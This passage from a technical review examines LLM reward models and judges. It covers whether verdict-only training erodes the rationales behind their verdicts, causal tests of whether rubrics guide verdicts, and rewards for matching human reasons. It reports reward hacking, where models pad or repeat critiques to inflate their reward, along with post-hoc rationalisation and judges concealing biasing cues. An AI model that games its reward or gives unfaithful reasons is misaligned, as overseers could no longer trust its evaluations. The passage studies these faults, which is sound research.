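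The creative-writing test in the MetaJudge study is useful because different annotators wrote its reasons. Three people judged each of its 207 pairs. Rationale consistency fell by about 16% of its starting value on HelpSteer3 and by about 30% on creative writing. If scores on individual pairs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3, sampling 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs would rarely produce a drop of 0.04 by chance, though differences between training runs could still contribute to it.

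The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 label each reason for seven flaws, including relying only on style, making an uncheckable claim, and praising one response without comparing it with the other. One-sided praise rose from 17.76% of reasons before training to 61.97% after verdict-only training. Uncheckable claims and comments about style also became more common. Before training, the model mostly cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. After training, it more often wrote that the code had a logical error without locating it, or that one response was more detailed.

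Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picks the winner first and then praises it. The figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that compares the responses carefully and writes down only the winner's strengths, since the reward does not require it to describe the comparison. The rise in praise may also explain part of the fall in rationale consistency, because the human lists for HelpSteer3 contain only problems. A model that switches from criticising the loser to praising the winner will match fewer items on those lists, even if it has detected the same differences.

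The STEP-GRM experiment is less open to this objection, because a criterion verdict is either right or wrong however the model words it. Chen and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to turn the annotators' comments on HelpSteer3 into reference evaluations. When a criterion in the model's rubric matched one in the reference, they checked whether the model had picked the right response on that criterion. Training on the final verdict alone raised its accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93%, while the accuracy of the criterion verdicts fell by more than four points.

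This result also has a weakness, because the two percentages may not refer to the same comparisons. The check covers only matched criteria, and the trained model may write different criteria from the starting model. The training curves provide some further support for the result. When Chen and colleagues removed the reward for criterion verdicts, the model's outcome reward kept rising while its agreement with a separate judge of individual criteria dropped sharply.

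A higher rate of spurious correctness doesn't always mean fewer sound evaluations. Training raised the RewardBench 2 accuracy of Lai and colleagues' 8B model from 82.7% to 89.2%. The share of correct verdicts with failed rationales rose slightly, but the fidelity score also rose, from 62.4% to 66.1%, so more evaluations had both a correct verdict and a sound rationale. The 14B model's fidelity score, however, fell on all three benchmarks, including from 44.5% to 40.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 70.2% to 62.5% on RewardBench 2.

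The RM-NLHF study's comparison of wording is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues counted 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in the critiques of a model trained only on verdicts, and 4,436 in those of a model that also learned from human critiques. The verdict-trained model relied on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". Because both models were trained, the comparison doesn't show whether verdict-only training narrowed the vocabulary or the human critiques widened it.

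The before-and-after results make it likely that verdict-only training can damage a model's reasons while improving its verdicts. The most likely explanation is that the reward gives the model no incentive to keep writing careful reasons once it can reach the same verdicts without them. Wang and colleagues describe the lost checks as "costly", but a reward that depends only on the verdict doesn't penalize long reasoning, so that alone cannot explain why the model drops them.

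### Different people, different valid reasons

All these rates depend on the reference rationales, and the same model can get quite different results with different references. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, the RM-NLHF study found flawed critiques in 26.1% of correct verdicts, while Lai and colleagues found failed rationales in 12.4%. The first study measured how much the model's critique overlapped with the annotators', and the second checked whether the model's rationale named the decisive reason. Neither is the true rate, and such a percentage means little unless the test used is also reported.

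The main difficulty is that people can prefer the same response for different good reasons. Suppose that 10% of a model's correct verdicts have unsound reasons and the checker catches all of them. If it also rejects 15% of the sound rationales because their reasons are missing from the reference, the measured rate is 10% + 0.15 × 90%, or 23.5%. More than half of the rejected rationales would then be sound.

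Lai and colleagues accept that their test could reject sound rationales but think this matters little in practice. Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail the test, so they infer that the valid reasons for a preference are mostly the same for any good judge. This is a reasonable argument against a very high rate of false rejections. If GPT-5 fails in only 11.7% of cases, the test cannot be rejecting much more than that share of its sound rationales. But this limit applies only to models that reason like the reference, and a smaller model that notices different things could have more of its sound rationales rejected.

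The references also come from a language model, which may make strong models look better than they are. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all of them. For HelpSteer3, the researchers told it to combine three annotators' comments and treat their findings as the truth. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have no such comments, so the researchers gave it the label and told it to explain why the preferred response was better, without choosing a winner itself. If it found no important difference, it had to explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justified the label.

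A reference written this way is itself a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that its reasons were written to fit a verdict already decided. It may still be correct, since knowing the answer can help a model find the decisive error. But if the label is wrong or the responses are equally good, the reference will contain an invented reason, and a reward model will fail unless it gives the same reason.

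The results for the nine models in the table hint that strong models agree with Gemini 3 Pro more readily than with people. The four models with the lowest rates of spurious correctness all have lower rates on PPE-Preference, where the reasons came from Gemini 3 Pro, than on HelpSteer3, where they came from people. GPT-5's rate, for example, is 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and 6.9% on PPE-Preference, which is about two fifths lower. Qwen3-14B's rate is lower on PPE-Preference by less than a tenth, and RRM-32B's is higher. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

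Gemini 3 Pro's result of 5.6% calls for the most caution because the model wrote the references, judged whether each rationale matched them, and was itself one of the models being judged. Its verdict agrees with the label on only 62.7% of PPE-Preference pairs, yet it rejected just 1.6% of its own rationales for those correct verdicts. Some of this may be real skill, since it also does well on rationale consistency, where GPT-5 prepared the human points and a Qwen model did the matching. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest rate on HelpSteer3 is GPT-5's 11.7%.

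### How reliable are the automatic judges?

Lai and colleagues checked their meta-judge against people on the rationales for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. It had an F1 score of 0.90 against the human decisions. This is good agreement, but if people approved about 60% of those rationales, as the rate for the whole benchmark suggests, a meta-judge that approved everything would already score 0.75. Other models also disagree with Gemini 3 Pro fairly often about individual HelpSteer3 rationales. The four open models tested as replacements had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.84 against its decisions.

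MetaJudge's scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced the Qwen evaluator with DeepSeek-R1. The two sets of scores had an $R^2$ of 0.983 and typically differed by less than 0.01. The models also ranked similarly on HelpSteer3 and the creative-writing set, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to first place in creative writing. These checks support comparisons between models more strongly than judgments of single rationales, because errors on individual pairs can cancel in an average over 1,000 pairs, and two evaluators can make the same mistake.

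The human points can also be doubtful. In one MetaJudge example, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One response suggests that the politician Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and explains that this would have been a metaphor. The annotators rightly object that it gives no source for the remark. But the extracted list also includes the objections that the response doesn't refute the claim of hypnosis and that its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. Explaining that a remark was metaphorical is one way to refute a literal reading of it. DeepSeek-R1 defended that discussion and scored zero on the pair. It deserved to lose credit for praising the unsourced remark, but its defence of the discussion of metaphor was at least arguable.

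Annotators from another country or culture might also stress different points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques in HelpSteer3 may not transfer to groups with other preferences. This hardly matters for factual errors, but for warmth or politeness, one group could reject a reason that another considers sound.

A checker that looks for matches can also be too lenient. The echoing evaluation of the two emails, for example, favours A on all four criteria. If the annotators noted that B exceeds the word limit, B leaves the refusal open and A is curt, the evaluation matches the first two points and contradicts the third. It also claims without support that A's reason is more convincing. Its rationale consistency on this pair would be 2/3, well above the best model's average. Two of its four points match, so its F1 score would be 0.57, above the 0.5 threshold that RM-NLHF uses to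 accept a critique during training. R-Align's meta-judge would find both decisive reasons and might also pass the evaluation, although its instructions tell it to reject invented reasons too. Of the measures used in these studies, only the accuracy of criterion verdicts would mark the judgment on warmth as wrong, and it would still miss the claim about A's reason because the annotators never mentioned it.

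## Does the rubric guide the verdict or justify it afterwards?

A model's stated reasons can match human reasons perfectly and still play no part in its choice. Suppose a judge picks the shorter of two emails because it is biased toward short text, then writes an evaluation that cites the word limit. Human annotators would agree with every line, yet the judge would have picked the same email whatever rubric it had written. To learn whether a rubric guides the verdict, researchers have to change the rubric and see whether the verdict changes.

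### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A written evaluation can be good in four separate ways:

- Its reasons agree with the reasons people gave.
- Each criterion verdict is true of the two responses.
- The criteria suit the task.
- The rubric affects the verdict, so that a different rubric could have led to a different verdict.

Only the rubric's effect on the verdict distinguishes guidance from post-hoc rationalisation. The invented evaluations of the two emails below show that this effect can be present or absent regardless of the other three.

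| Evaluation | Agrees with people | True criterion verdicts | Suitable criteria | Affects the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge always picks the shorter email, then writes the sound evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rubric covers only warmth and a friendly closing, B wins on both, and the judge therefore picks B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The rubric has the right four criteria, but the judge counts 75 words in B and therefore picks B for its warmth | No | No | Yes | Yes |
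| The judge picks A because it keeps to the word limit, while the annotators wrote only that B leaves the refusal open | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reason given by the judge in the bottom row was true and relevant, and it determined the verdict, but the judge would still fail a comparison with the annotators' reasons. A mismatch with human reasons therefore doesn't prove that a judge rationalised its verdict, and the top row shows that a judge can rationalise even when its reasons match.

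Papers on reward models often infer rationalisation from the other properties. Chen and colleagues, for example, conclude from the drop in agreement on individual criteria that their model learned to bend its judgments toward the final preference. That is plausible, but the drop could also occur in a model that derives its final verdict from its criterion verdicts. In the echoing evaluation of the emails, adding up the four criterion verdicts would still give A, even though some of them are wrong. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and agreement, but don't test whether altering a rubric changes the final verdict.

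### What a causal test needs

A causal test keeps the prompt and both responses fixed, written together as $x$, and replaces the rubric $r$ with another rubric $r'$. The effect on the verdict is

$$E = P(v = A \mid x, r) - P(v = A \mid x, r').$$

Researchers can edit one criterion, remove the rubric, or substitute one from another source. In the email example, they might change "at most 80 words" to "at least 100 words" and check whether the verdict shifts toward B. But if the user's request still mentions 80 words, a sensible judge might ignore the edited criterion, so an unchanged verdict is hard to interpret.

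Some verdicts change between runs even when the input stays the same, because language models vary in their output. If a judge reverses 8% of its verdicts when it repeats the same task, a 10% reversal rate after an edit is weak evidence that the edit mattered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) compares the effect of its edits with the judges' variation between repeated runs. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) controls for wording by comparing a change in one criterion's meaning with a paraphrase of the same criterion. If the paraphrase moved the verdict just as much, the change in meaning couldn't be the cause.

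Removing text creates a different problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and forces an answer. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model then gives its original answer, the causal importance of the reasoning is

$$CIR = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T),$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. A score of zero means that the answer depends on the question alone. But *CRoS* (2026) objects that cutting the text also takes away information, so the score mixes the role of the reasoning with the loss of its contents. Models that received rewards for high scores on such measures learned to write less informative reasoning. Only 27% and 30% of their reasoning texts explicitly derived the final answer, against 74% with the method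 that the paper proposes.

To test whether a rubric guides the verdict, an experiment also has to measure how much the verdict changes, not just how much accuracy changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a reasoning step's importance for reaching the correct answer from its importance for reaching the answer the model actually gave. If adding a rubric corrects ten verdicts out of a hundred and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the rubric changed a fifth of the verdicts.

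### Do judges follow the rubrics they receive?

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) ran two experiments on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is the more polished one. They trained two judges on verdicts and format, starting from the open models Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B. The original versions of these models wrote the rubrics. Each rubric had a checklist of yes/no questions and a short explanation of how they followed from the prompt.

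In the first experiment, each judge evaluated every pair with and without one randomly sampled rubric, and the researchers recorded the change in the probability of the correct verdict:

$$\Delta = p(l \mid x, r) - p(l \mid x).$$

For both judges, most values of $\Delta$ were close to zero. Among the rubrics that affected the Tulu3 judge, harmful ones clearly outnumbered helpful ones. The split was more balanced for Qwen3.

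A judge that uses the rubric can still show a shift near zero, because a criterion that repeats the user's 80-word limit, for example, gives a competent judge no new information. The second experiment therefore looked at the best and worst rubrics. The researchers sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5, counting 4 and 5 as good and 1 and 2 as bad. They then tested the judges on 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric.

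| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Rubric rated good | Rubric rated bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Every column uses the same pairs, so the difference between good and bad rubrics (25 points for Qwen3) must come from the rubrics. Qwen3's gain from good rubrics is more than three standard errors if the columns are treated as independent samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Tulu3's gain is only about two standard errors.

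It is less clear what made a rubric "good", because GPT-5 rated each one both on how well it captured the intent of the prompt and on how well it distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one. A rubric could therefore earn a high rating by favouring the chosen response. For the emails, a rubric containing only brevity criteria would separate A from B very well but would be a poor guide to writing refusals. The experiment shows that the text of a rubric can move these judges in either direction, but it is weaker evidence that criteria chosen purely for their fit to the task would raise accuracy as much.

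*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having people write the rubrics from the user's instruction, without seeing the responses. Two annotators worked independently on each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into 2 to 10 yes/no items. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs from existing datasets, covering chat, instruction following, science, code and safety. The researchers tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it derived from the instruction, and with the human rubric.

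| Judge | No rubric | Self-generated rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Replacing a self-generated rubric with a human one raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points. Self-generated rubrics added only 2 to 7 points over using no rubric for every judge except DeepSeek-v3.2, which gained 19. Those gains may not come entirely from the criteria, because the judges without a rubric had to answer with no intermediate reasoning.

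More computation did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Letting the models revise their rubrics also made little difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly selected human criteria and 85.3% with eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these judges are limited more by their choice of criteria than by their ability to apply them.

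The size of the gap is partly due to how they chose the pairs. They kept pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, and pairs on which judge models had made several reasoning errors. Judges without help were bound to do badly on these pairs, and human rubrics would probably add less on ordinary ones.

In one of the benchmark's cases, a rubric guides a judge to the wrong verdict. A user asks for code that converts every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric requires the response to say that this is unrealistic and to define a supported subset. The model's rubric instead requires particular software libraries and design patterns that the user never mentioned. Following this rubric, the judge rejected the honest response as incomplete and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle all cases.

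Other cases show the opposite fault. In one, the human rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a program. The judge correctly noted that response B didn't meet this requirement but chose B anyway because its explanation was better. The criteria and the judge's assessment of B against them were sound, but the final verdict didn't follow from them.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that a small judge model often gave the same verdict after a criterion was reversed. They took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by clinicians, and had a language model reverse the meaning of one criterion in each. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether a response met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. Its verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma wrote the response and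 32.2% when Llama did.

The researchers assume that a good judge would reverse its verdict whenever the criterion is reversed, which is too strict. If the criterion "recommends seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", a response that doesn't mention doctors fails both. Such cases could account for many of the missing reversals. But the judge also did poorly when Bagaria and colleagues left the criterion unchanged and had it judge one response written to satisfy the criterion and another written to violate it. It gave the expected pair of verdicts in 37.7% of 493 cases.

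Larger judges have a related weakness. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the numbers on the rating scale without changing the meaning of the quality descriptions. All seven judges, three of them proprietary, partly followed the numbers instead of the descriptions, some much more than others.

### Why obeying a rubric doesn't rule out rationalisation

All these experiments give the judge its rubric as an input, so they can show that a rubric can change the verdict. They cannot show where the rubric comes from when the judge writes its own, which is when rationalisation happens.

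A rubric could determine a judge's verdict and also rationalise a preference the judge already had. For example, a judge that sees both emails might lean toward B because it is longer, and then write a rubric about warmth nine times out of ten. Suppose it also always follows the rubric it is given. If researchers swapped in a rubric about the word limit, the judge would switch to A every time, which is the best possible result in a causal test. Without the swap, it would still pick B nine times out of ten, because its initial preference shaped the criteria.

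For a full test, researchers would therefore have to edit the rubric to see whether the verdict changes accordingly. They would also have to change which response the judge is inclined to prefer, for instance by putting a misleading label on one, to see whether the criteria shift to support that preference. The self-generated rubrics in *RubricBench* don't provide this second test, because the judges derived them from the instruction before checking the responses, which is not the case in RM-R1 and STEP-GRM.

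### Tests on reasoning that judges write themselves

No published study appears to have edited a rubric that a judge wrote for itself and then let the judge finish its evaluation. The closest experiment, in *Judging in Latent Space*, used a rubric supplied by the researchers and a judge whose reasoning consists of internal vectors instead of words. The researchers changed one criterion to favour a chosen response and recorded the judge's reasoning under the changed rubric. They then replayed this reasoning in a fresh context with the original rubric. The judge's preference still shifted in the direction of the changed criterion, so the reasoning alone was enough to produce the effect.

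Removing the judge's reasoning altogether is a cruder test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested the same judges with and without an explanation before the verdict. On easy comparisons, most judges became less consistent without the explanation. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B got much worse, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. DeepSeek-GRM similarly lost accuracy when it didn't write its own criteria. These results suggest that writing reasons helps many judges on average, but they don't show whether a particular rubric's content decided a particular case.

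#### Reading the verdict early

If a judge chooses its verdict before it writes the rubric, that choice should be detectable at that point. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studied models solving ordinary reasoning problems and could often predict the final answer from a model's internal activations before the written reasoning began. Pushing the activations toward another answer made the model change its answer, and some of the reasoning that followed invented premises to support the new one. This is direct evidence that language models can reason toward an answer they have already chosen, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a reward model that writes rubrics.

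A simpler method is to force the judge to answer at once and read the probabilities of A and B. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. A forced answer on such pairs mostly reflected the order of the responses. When the researchers swapped them, the forced answer flipped 89.7% of the time, against 47.5% for verdicts read after the judge had finished writing. The forced answer therefore did not record a decision the judge had already made. When judges did open with a letter, their reasoning led them to the other one on up to 5.5% of pairs. This low figure doesn't establish that the reasoning merely defends the opening letter, because a careful judge would also usually confirm a correct first impression.

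Reading the probabilities at the end is no better. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the judge wrote its reasoning before its verdict, and the median probability of the verdict it gave was 1.000. By then the reasoning already contained the decision, and the verdict only repeated it. The probability therefore doesn't show whether the judge reached that decision in the last sentence of its reasoning or before the first.

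Measuring a judge's activations has a similar limit. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) edited the activations of 41 judges and found that an edit could flip the verdict at layers earlier than the first one where a probe could read it. So even if a probe finds no verdict before the rubric is written, the verdict may already be determined.

#### Biasing cues

Cue experiments change a detail that should not affect the verdict and check whether the judge's written reasons mention it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, to pairs of responses and then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of factual answers, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points. On 100 pairs of creative texts, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Neither judge mentioned the dates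 in its reasons. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned them in about half of their reasons on the factual answers, but the dates still affected their choices. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier found that GPT-4o and Gemini did not mention such cues in their reasons.

The reasons in these judgments were incomplete, since they left out something that had changed the verdict. But Marioriyad and colleagues required each judge to give its choice before its reason, so the visible reason could not have guided the choice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that write the rubric first. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a label might lead a judge to think harder about warmth, and warmth might then actually decide the case.

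Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges are harder to sway when they must work in a fixed order. They gave five small open models pairs of summaries, with labels that named a language model or an older program as the source. Most pairs were two paraphrases with the same content. In the first procedure, the judge gave a direct verdict. In the second, its prompt also listed four criteria. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes with quotations for each criterion and locked the notes before it assigned scores. The models first judged the pairs with false labels and were then given the true ones. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases under the first two procedures and in 5% to 22% with locked notes.

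Listing the criteria in the prompt also didn't protect against padding. When the researchers lengthened one summary with redundant text, judges given the criteria shifted toward it by 9 to 14 percentage points, more than the 4 to 11 points for judges that gave a direct verdict. Judges with locked notes shifted by at most 2 points. Listing the criteria may not have helped because the prompt still asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge never had to write down its judgment on each criterion first.

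The measure closest to rationalisation was how much the explanation changed when the labels changed but the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report values of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 corresponds to unrelated texts. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should hardly differ more than unrelated texts do, so these values are difficult to interpret. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals. Its results favour writing the evidence down before the verdict, but the researchers varied only the labels and the padding, not the locked notes, so it remains open whether the notes determined the scores.

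## Can a reward model be trained to give the reasons that people give?

Three research groups have trained reward models by rewarding them for matching reference rationales, and each found that the models' reasons matched more often than after training on verdicts alone. RationaleRM, by Wang and colleagues, who also built the MetaJudge measure, and RM-NLHF, by a different Wang and colleagues, both take their references from the comments of HelpSteer3's annotators. R-Align, by Lai and colleagues, uses references written by Gemini 3 Pro, like those in their benchmark, so much of what a model learns from it is how Gemini explains a human preference.

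### How each method computes the reward

RationaleRM's prompt asks for the same ordered list of reasons as MetaJudge, followed by one of five verdicts that range from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. A second model again matches the reasons with the human points. The reward for the reasons is their average precision, a measure from information retrieval that is higher when the matches come early in the list:

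$$AP = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} m_k P_k$$

Here $H$ is the set of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. The total reward is the average precision multiplied by the usual verdict reward of 1 or 0.

In RM-NLHF, GPT-5-mini computes the F1 score between the model's core arguments and the human ones, regardless of their order. The reward is

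$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and } F_1 \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is correct and } F_1 > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues don't report the value they used.

R-Align gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and a meta-judge finds that the rationale includes the decisive reasons in the reference, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues considered Gemini 3 Pro too expensive to use as the meta-judge during training, so they used GPT-OSS-120B, the open model whose decisions agreed most closely with Gemini's.

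### One evaluation under all three rewards

Suppose that the annotators gave four reasons for preferring email A, all of them faults in B: it has 130 words, it leaves the refusal open, it gives its reason only in the last line, and it apologises too often. The reward model prefers A and lists three reasons:

1. B exceeds the limit of 80 words.
2. B's first sentence doesn't mention the invitation.
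3. B might leave the host hoping for a yes.

The first and third reasons match human ones. The second is true, but no annotator mentioned it.

For RationaleRM, the first reason has a precision of 1, because one reason out of one matches. The third has a precision of 2/3. The average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.417, and it stays the same because the verdict is correct.

For RM-NLHF, two of the model's three arguments match human arguments, so precision is 2/3. The model found two of the four human arguments, so recall is 1/2. The F1 score is 0.571, which is enough for the bonus.

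R-Align's result depends on which human reason is decisive in the reference. If the word limit is decisive, the model receives 1 because it listed that reason. If the late explanation is decisive, the model receives 0, even though its verdict is right and it listed half of the human reasons.

| Evaluation | Verdict-only | RationaleRM | RM-NLHF | R-Align |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three reasons above, verdict A | 1 | 0.417 | 1 + λ | 1 or 0 |
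| The same three reasons, verdict B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No matching reason, verdict A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All four human reasons, verdict A | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 |

As an exception, RM-NLHF instructs GPT-5-mini to count only the fatal error when the human critique identifies one, such as a serious factual mistake or a harmful statement. If GPT-5-mini classified the broken word limit as fatal, one of the reward model's three reasons would match the only human argument that counted, for a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3. The F1 score would be exactly 0.5, and the reward model would miss the bonus. With only two reasons, including the matching one, it would score 0.667. The exception therefore favours short critiques that concentrate on the worst error.

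### What multiplying changes

Adding the average precision to the verdict reward would give the example a reward of 1.417, but it would also give 0.417 to the same reasons followed by the wrong verdict. Multiplying the two removes the reward for a wrong verdict, and also for a correct verdict without a matching reason. RM-NLHF is a compromise that adds a bonus only to correct verdicts.

The difference matters more after GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. Suppose that, of eight evaluations of the emails, three have the correct verdict and the reasons in the example, three have the correct verdict but no matching reason, and two have the wrong verdict.

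| Reward | Correct verdict, matching reasons | Correct verdict, no matching reason | Wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict-only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| RM-NLHF with λ = 1 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| RationaleRM | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

RationaleRM lowers the probability of a correct verdict with unmatched reasons as much as that of a wrong verdict. RM-NLHF penalises such a verdict only slightly when the bonus is 1, and with a bonus of 0.2 the verdict's advantage would be +0.36, so training would make it more probable. If R-Align's meta-judge passed the three matching evaluations, R-Align's reward would produce the same advantages as RationaleRM's under GRPO, although Lai and colleagues trained with PPO.

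Multiplying can also prevent the model from learning from difficult pairs. If none of the eight evaluations contains a matching reason, RationaleRM gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from the pair, even if half of the verdicts were right, whereas RM-NLHF still learns from the verdicts.

Rewarding only the reasons doesn't work. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on average precision alone, it learned to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. The model writes its reasons before the verdict, but good reasons alone didn't lead it to the right choice, which suggests that the connection between the two can weaken when it isn't rewarded. The product restores the reward for the verdict, but it doesn't test whether the verdict follows from the reasons.

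### How models gamed the match

RM-NLHF first rewarded recall, the share of the human points that the model finds. With Gemini 2.5 Pro making the comparison and all critique points included, recall agreed with the hand labels in 46 of 49 cases, more than any other method tested. In training, however, the model learned to write too many critiques, since each additional one might match a human one. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

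The F1 score discourages this because unmatched arguments lower precision. But Wang and colleagues found that after many more training steps the model began repeating identical critiques. Its outputs became very long and its process reward rose unreasonably, while its verdict reward fell. They then instructed GPT-5-mini to check for repeated points first and give a score of zero if it found any.

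Average precision can still encourage the same behaviour to some extent. Adding a reason to the end of the list raises the reward if the reason is matched and doesn't lower it otherwise. In the email example, a fourth reason about the excessive apologies would add 0.19, and a false accusation in the same place would leave the reward unchanged. RationaleRM fixes the length of the list when testing models but not when training them, so a model has an incentive to add more reasons during training. The incentive weakens further down a list of mostly unmatched reasons, because a late match then adds little.

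The results suggest that RationaleRM's model rarely gave vague reasons. Wang and colleagues classed 98.7% of its reasons as citing concrete evidence, though a reason can cite a particular line of code and still be wrong about it. One-sided praise, which had risen to 61.97% of reasons under verdict-only training, fell to 0.05%, partly because the references contain only faults.

### Results against verdict-only training

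Each group compared its method with a model trained in the same way except for the reward.

| Method and model | Measure | Verdict-only | With reasons rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RationaleRM, 14B | Mean accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| RationaleRM, 30B | The same | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| RM-NLHF, 7B | Mean score on seven benchmarks, as reported | 0.6158 | 0.6481 |
| RM-NLHF, 7B | The same, recalculated | 0.6158 | 0.6344 |
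| R-Align, 14B | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align, 14B | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 (lower is better) | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| R-Align, 8B | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 (lower is better) | 44.6% | 34.6% |

RationaleRM has the largest gains in verdict accuracy. The 14B model improved from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench, or about 32 more correct verdicts out of 350. Just over half of those were on knowledge questions. The 30B model gained 6.3 points on JudgeBench, improving in reasoning, knowledge and code but not in mathematics. On RM-Bench, the 14B model gained 3.1 points and the 30B model gained 2.2. The 14B model's nine-point gain on JudgeBench is unlikely to be sampling noise, though each figure comes from a single training run.

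The two versions of RationaleRM earned nearly the same verdict reward during training, but the version trained on reasons did better on new benchmarks. This supports the view that good reasons help a reward model judge responses unlike those in its training data. The improvement might also come from the extra information in the references. A label only identifies the winning response, while several points made by people also identify faults to look for. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, and they may be closely related.

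RM-NLHF's 7B model improved on verdict-only training by about 1.9 points, not the reported 3.2. Its seven listed benchmark scores average 0.6344, but the reported average is 0.6481. The averages reported for the comparison models match their individual scores. The 7B model improved on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.4 points on LitBench, a test of creative writing, and 3.2 points on RewardBench 2.

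The recalculated average also changes the comparison with a variant that gave the bonus even when the verdict was wrong. That variant averaged 0.6282, so restricting the bonus to correct verdicts raised the average by about 0.6 points, not 2.0. The training curves also give some support for the restriction. Both versions improved at the same rate at first, but the critiques of the unrestricted version later stopped improving or got worse.

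Wang and colleagues also compare RM-NLHF with other reward models built on the same base model. At 7B, RM-R1 scored 0.5759 and RRM 0.5895, but those models were trained on different data, so the larger gap is weaker evidence about the effect of the reward. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model of similar size, scored 0.6867 without writing any reasons. The 32B version of RM-NLHF scored 0.7296 and beat all the scalar models in the comparison, including one with 70 billion parameters.

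R-Align improved the reasons far more than the verdicts. Spurious correctness fell on all three benchmarks for both model sizes. On HelpSteer3, the 14B model's fidelity score was 44.5% before any training, 40.1% after verdict-only training and 54.0% after R-Align, so R-Align did more than prevent the damage that verdict-only training causes. Verdict accuracy changed by less than one point in five of the six comparisons and rose from 88.1% to 92.0% in the sixth, the 14B model on RewardBench 2.

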